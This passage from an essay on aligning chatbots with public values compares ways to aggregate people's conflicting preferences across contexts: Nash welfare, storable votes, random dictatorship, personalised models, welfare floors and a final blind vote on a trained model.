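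*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2017) treats influence over public decisions as something to share fairly. One rule in the paper, maximum Nash welfare, picks the combination with the largest product of everyone's satisfaction. If satisfaction is the number of contexts in which a person gets their way, this rule produces the six-to-four split. It also avoids leaving anyone with nothing where possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

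In Dan's group, this rule rejects the compromise because Fay's zero makes its product zero. Comfort everywhere scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, the highest of any combination, so the rule keeps it even though most of the group would vote against it. Organisers have to decide whether satisfying a majority matters more than making sure that everyone wins somewhere.

Proportional rules can also make the multiple-elections paradox worse. Of the 100 participants, 60 want exactly the combination with comfort in every context, but none wants the six-to-four split. The minority gets its share only because in four contexts the chatbot follows the value that 60% of participants judged less wise. This is easier to defend for matters of taste than for decisions like how to respond to a user in danger.

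Organisers could give participants storable votes, which Baharav and colleagues mention. Participants can save these votes for the decisions they care about most. In the version where Ana, Ben and Chloe each care most about the context they lost, each could save three votes for that context. Candour would then win every context by three votes to none, and all three would prefer this to the comforting chatbot that separate votes produced. But they would have to know about all the contexts before spending their votes, and participants in the trial saw only one scenario.

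Another way to share influence is to draw a participant at random for each question and answer as that person would want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this method, called a random dictatorship. If 60% of participants favour comfort for users in distress and the rest favour candour, about 60% of replies to those users will put comfort first and the rest will put candour first. Nobody can gain by misreporting their views, because a person's views count only when they are drawn.

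A random dictatorship doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the total benefit can fall to an arbitrarily small share of the best possible, for example when a few people have a great deal at stake and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences they studied. The randomness is also a problem for a chatbot, because two equally distressed users could get opposite treatment by chance.

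### Separate models for different people

If people disagree about how a chatbot should treat them, developers could give them different chatbots. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest personalised models for cycles that reflect a struggle over power. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a much more general case for personalisation. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled preferences will serve the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

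Two models would serve Dan's group much better than one. Gil and Hal could have a model that chooses comfort in every context. Dan, Eve and Fay could have one based on their majority choices, which would be candid in every context and agree with each of them in two of the three. All five people would then agree with most of what their model did, and the two models would match 12 of the 15 judgements instead of nine. But none of the three chose candour in every context, so the multiple-elections paradox would still occur among them. Only a separate model for each person would remove it completely.

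Expense is less of an obstacle to personalising models than it used to be. Gârbacea points to systems that store each user's preferences as a small add-on to a shared model and can run thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor. She also reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. This is good evidence that a model can learn how someone likes to write or read, but little evidence about how it would handle moral values, where the right answer may not be the one a user already prefers.

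The data would be harder to obtain. If organisers divided the trial's participants into five equal groups with a graph each, the average link would have at most three judgements. If 60% of a group supports a link, there is a 35% chance that most of three randomly chosen members would oppose it.

Personalisation also conflicts with a central aim of the moral graph, which is to help people find values wiser than their own. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to reconsider. She also warns that detailed profiles could make manipulation easier, reveal users' politics or health, and leave people with fewer shared facts. Her answer is "bounded personalization", which sorts a model's behaviour into three categories:

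- Developers can freely personalise style, tone, level of detail and similar features.
- Sensitive or value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people must stay the same for everyone.

Most of the contexts in a moral graph would fall into the second category, where her framework gives the least guidance. A Christian and a Muslim could each have a model that supports them in their faith, which would satisfy many of the participants who want equal treatment, but not the participant who objected to ChatGPT encouraging other faiths at all. Somebody would also have to decide which behaviours belong in the third category and what the common rules should be. If the public made those decisions one context at a time, the same paradoxes could arise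 in the shared part of the model.

### Estimating how each person would fare

Before asking people to vote on a finished model, organisers could estimate how it would affect each of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a score for this. For each question *z*, suppose a model can give one of two answers. Let *d*(*z*) be how much better a person thinks the first answer is than the second, and let *p*(*z*) be the probability that the model gives the first. The person's welfare is

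*U* = the average of *d*(*z*) × (*p*(*z*) − ½) over all the questions the model will receive

A model that tosses a coin each time scores zero, so a negative score means a person would be better off with the coin.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's three contexts are equally common. Ana thinks comfort is better by 1 point in two contexts and candour is better by 3 points in the other. Her score for a chatbot that is always comforting is (½ + ½ − 1½)/3, or about −0.17, and Ben and Chloe have the same score. All three would be better off with a coin toss, although each agrees with two of the three results. A chatbot that is always candid would give each of them about +0.17.

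Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping every person's score, or every group's, above a chosen floor. A floor of zero would have ruled out the comforting chatbot. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 people. The model with the highest total welfare, standard training and a random dictatorship all left some of these people with negative scores. Floors removed the worst results but reduced average welfare, and most of that reduction came from accommodating the preferences of a small number of people.

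The method could suit short interviews, because it doesn't require everyone to judge every question. It describes answers by a limited number of features, 15 in this test, and uses each person's choices to estimate how much they value each feature. It can then predict their views on questions they have never seen. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are only as good as the features. The method also assumes that developers know roughly which questions users will ask.

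The score's main weakness for judging a whole combination is that it adds up separate questions. It counts the same benefit to Lena from directive advice about relationships whether or not the chatbot is already directive about health and money. Someone who wants Christians and Muslims treated alike can't express that concern in any single question. The score can show that people lose in the contexts they care about most, but it misses objections to how the answers for different contexts fit together.

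### A final vote on behaviour

People can consider those objections if they see a model's behaviour in several contexts at once. Organisers could train a chatbot on the graph and show each participant a dozen of its conversations beside a rival model's versions of the same conversations. The rival could be the same chatbot before that training. Organisers could then ask participants which model they would rather see released. Participants should not know which model is which.

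With 500 participants, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, however many contexts the graph had. The vote would also test steps that come after the graph, such as whether the chatbot recognises the context it is in, and provide the evidence that the 2023 trial lacked about how a trained model behaves.

A participant who saw conversations from 12 of the 50 contexts would have a 24% chance of seeing any particular context, so about 120 of the 500 participants would see it. That would be enough for the organisers to notice if many people found the chatbot's behaviour there unacceptable. Random selection would often miss problems that involve two contexts, so some participants should see matched conversations, such as the same request from a Christian and a Muslim. Others should see several directive answers in a row, along with figures on how often the chatbot gives them.

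A vote for the new model would show only that most participants prefer it to one rival. A better combination could still exist. The organisers should therefore name the rival before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick one that is easy to beat.

If participants voted against the model, organisers could not tell from the vote alone which context was the problem. They could ask each participant to mark the conversation they objected to most and explain why. The answers might show that people disliked a winning value, or that the graph lacked a context, such as when a patient doesn't yet know the diagnosis. The organisers could then collect new judgements on that part of the graph and hold another vote.

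They should decide in advance how many times they will do this, because a group like Dan's could vote for one change after another and end up with the chatbot it started with.
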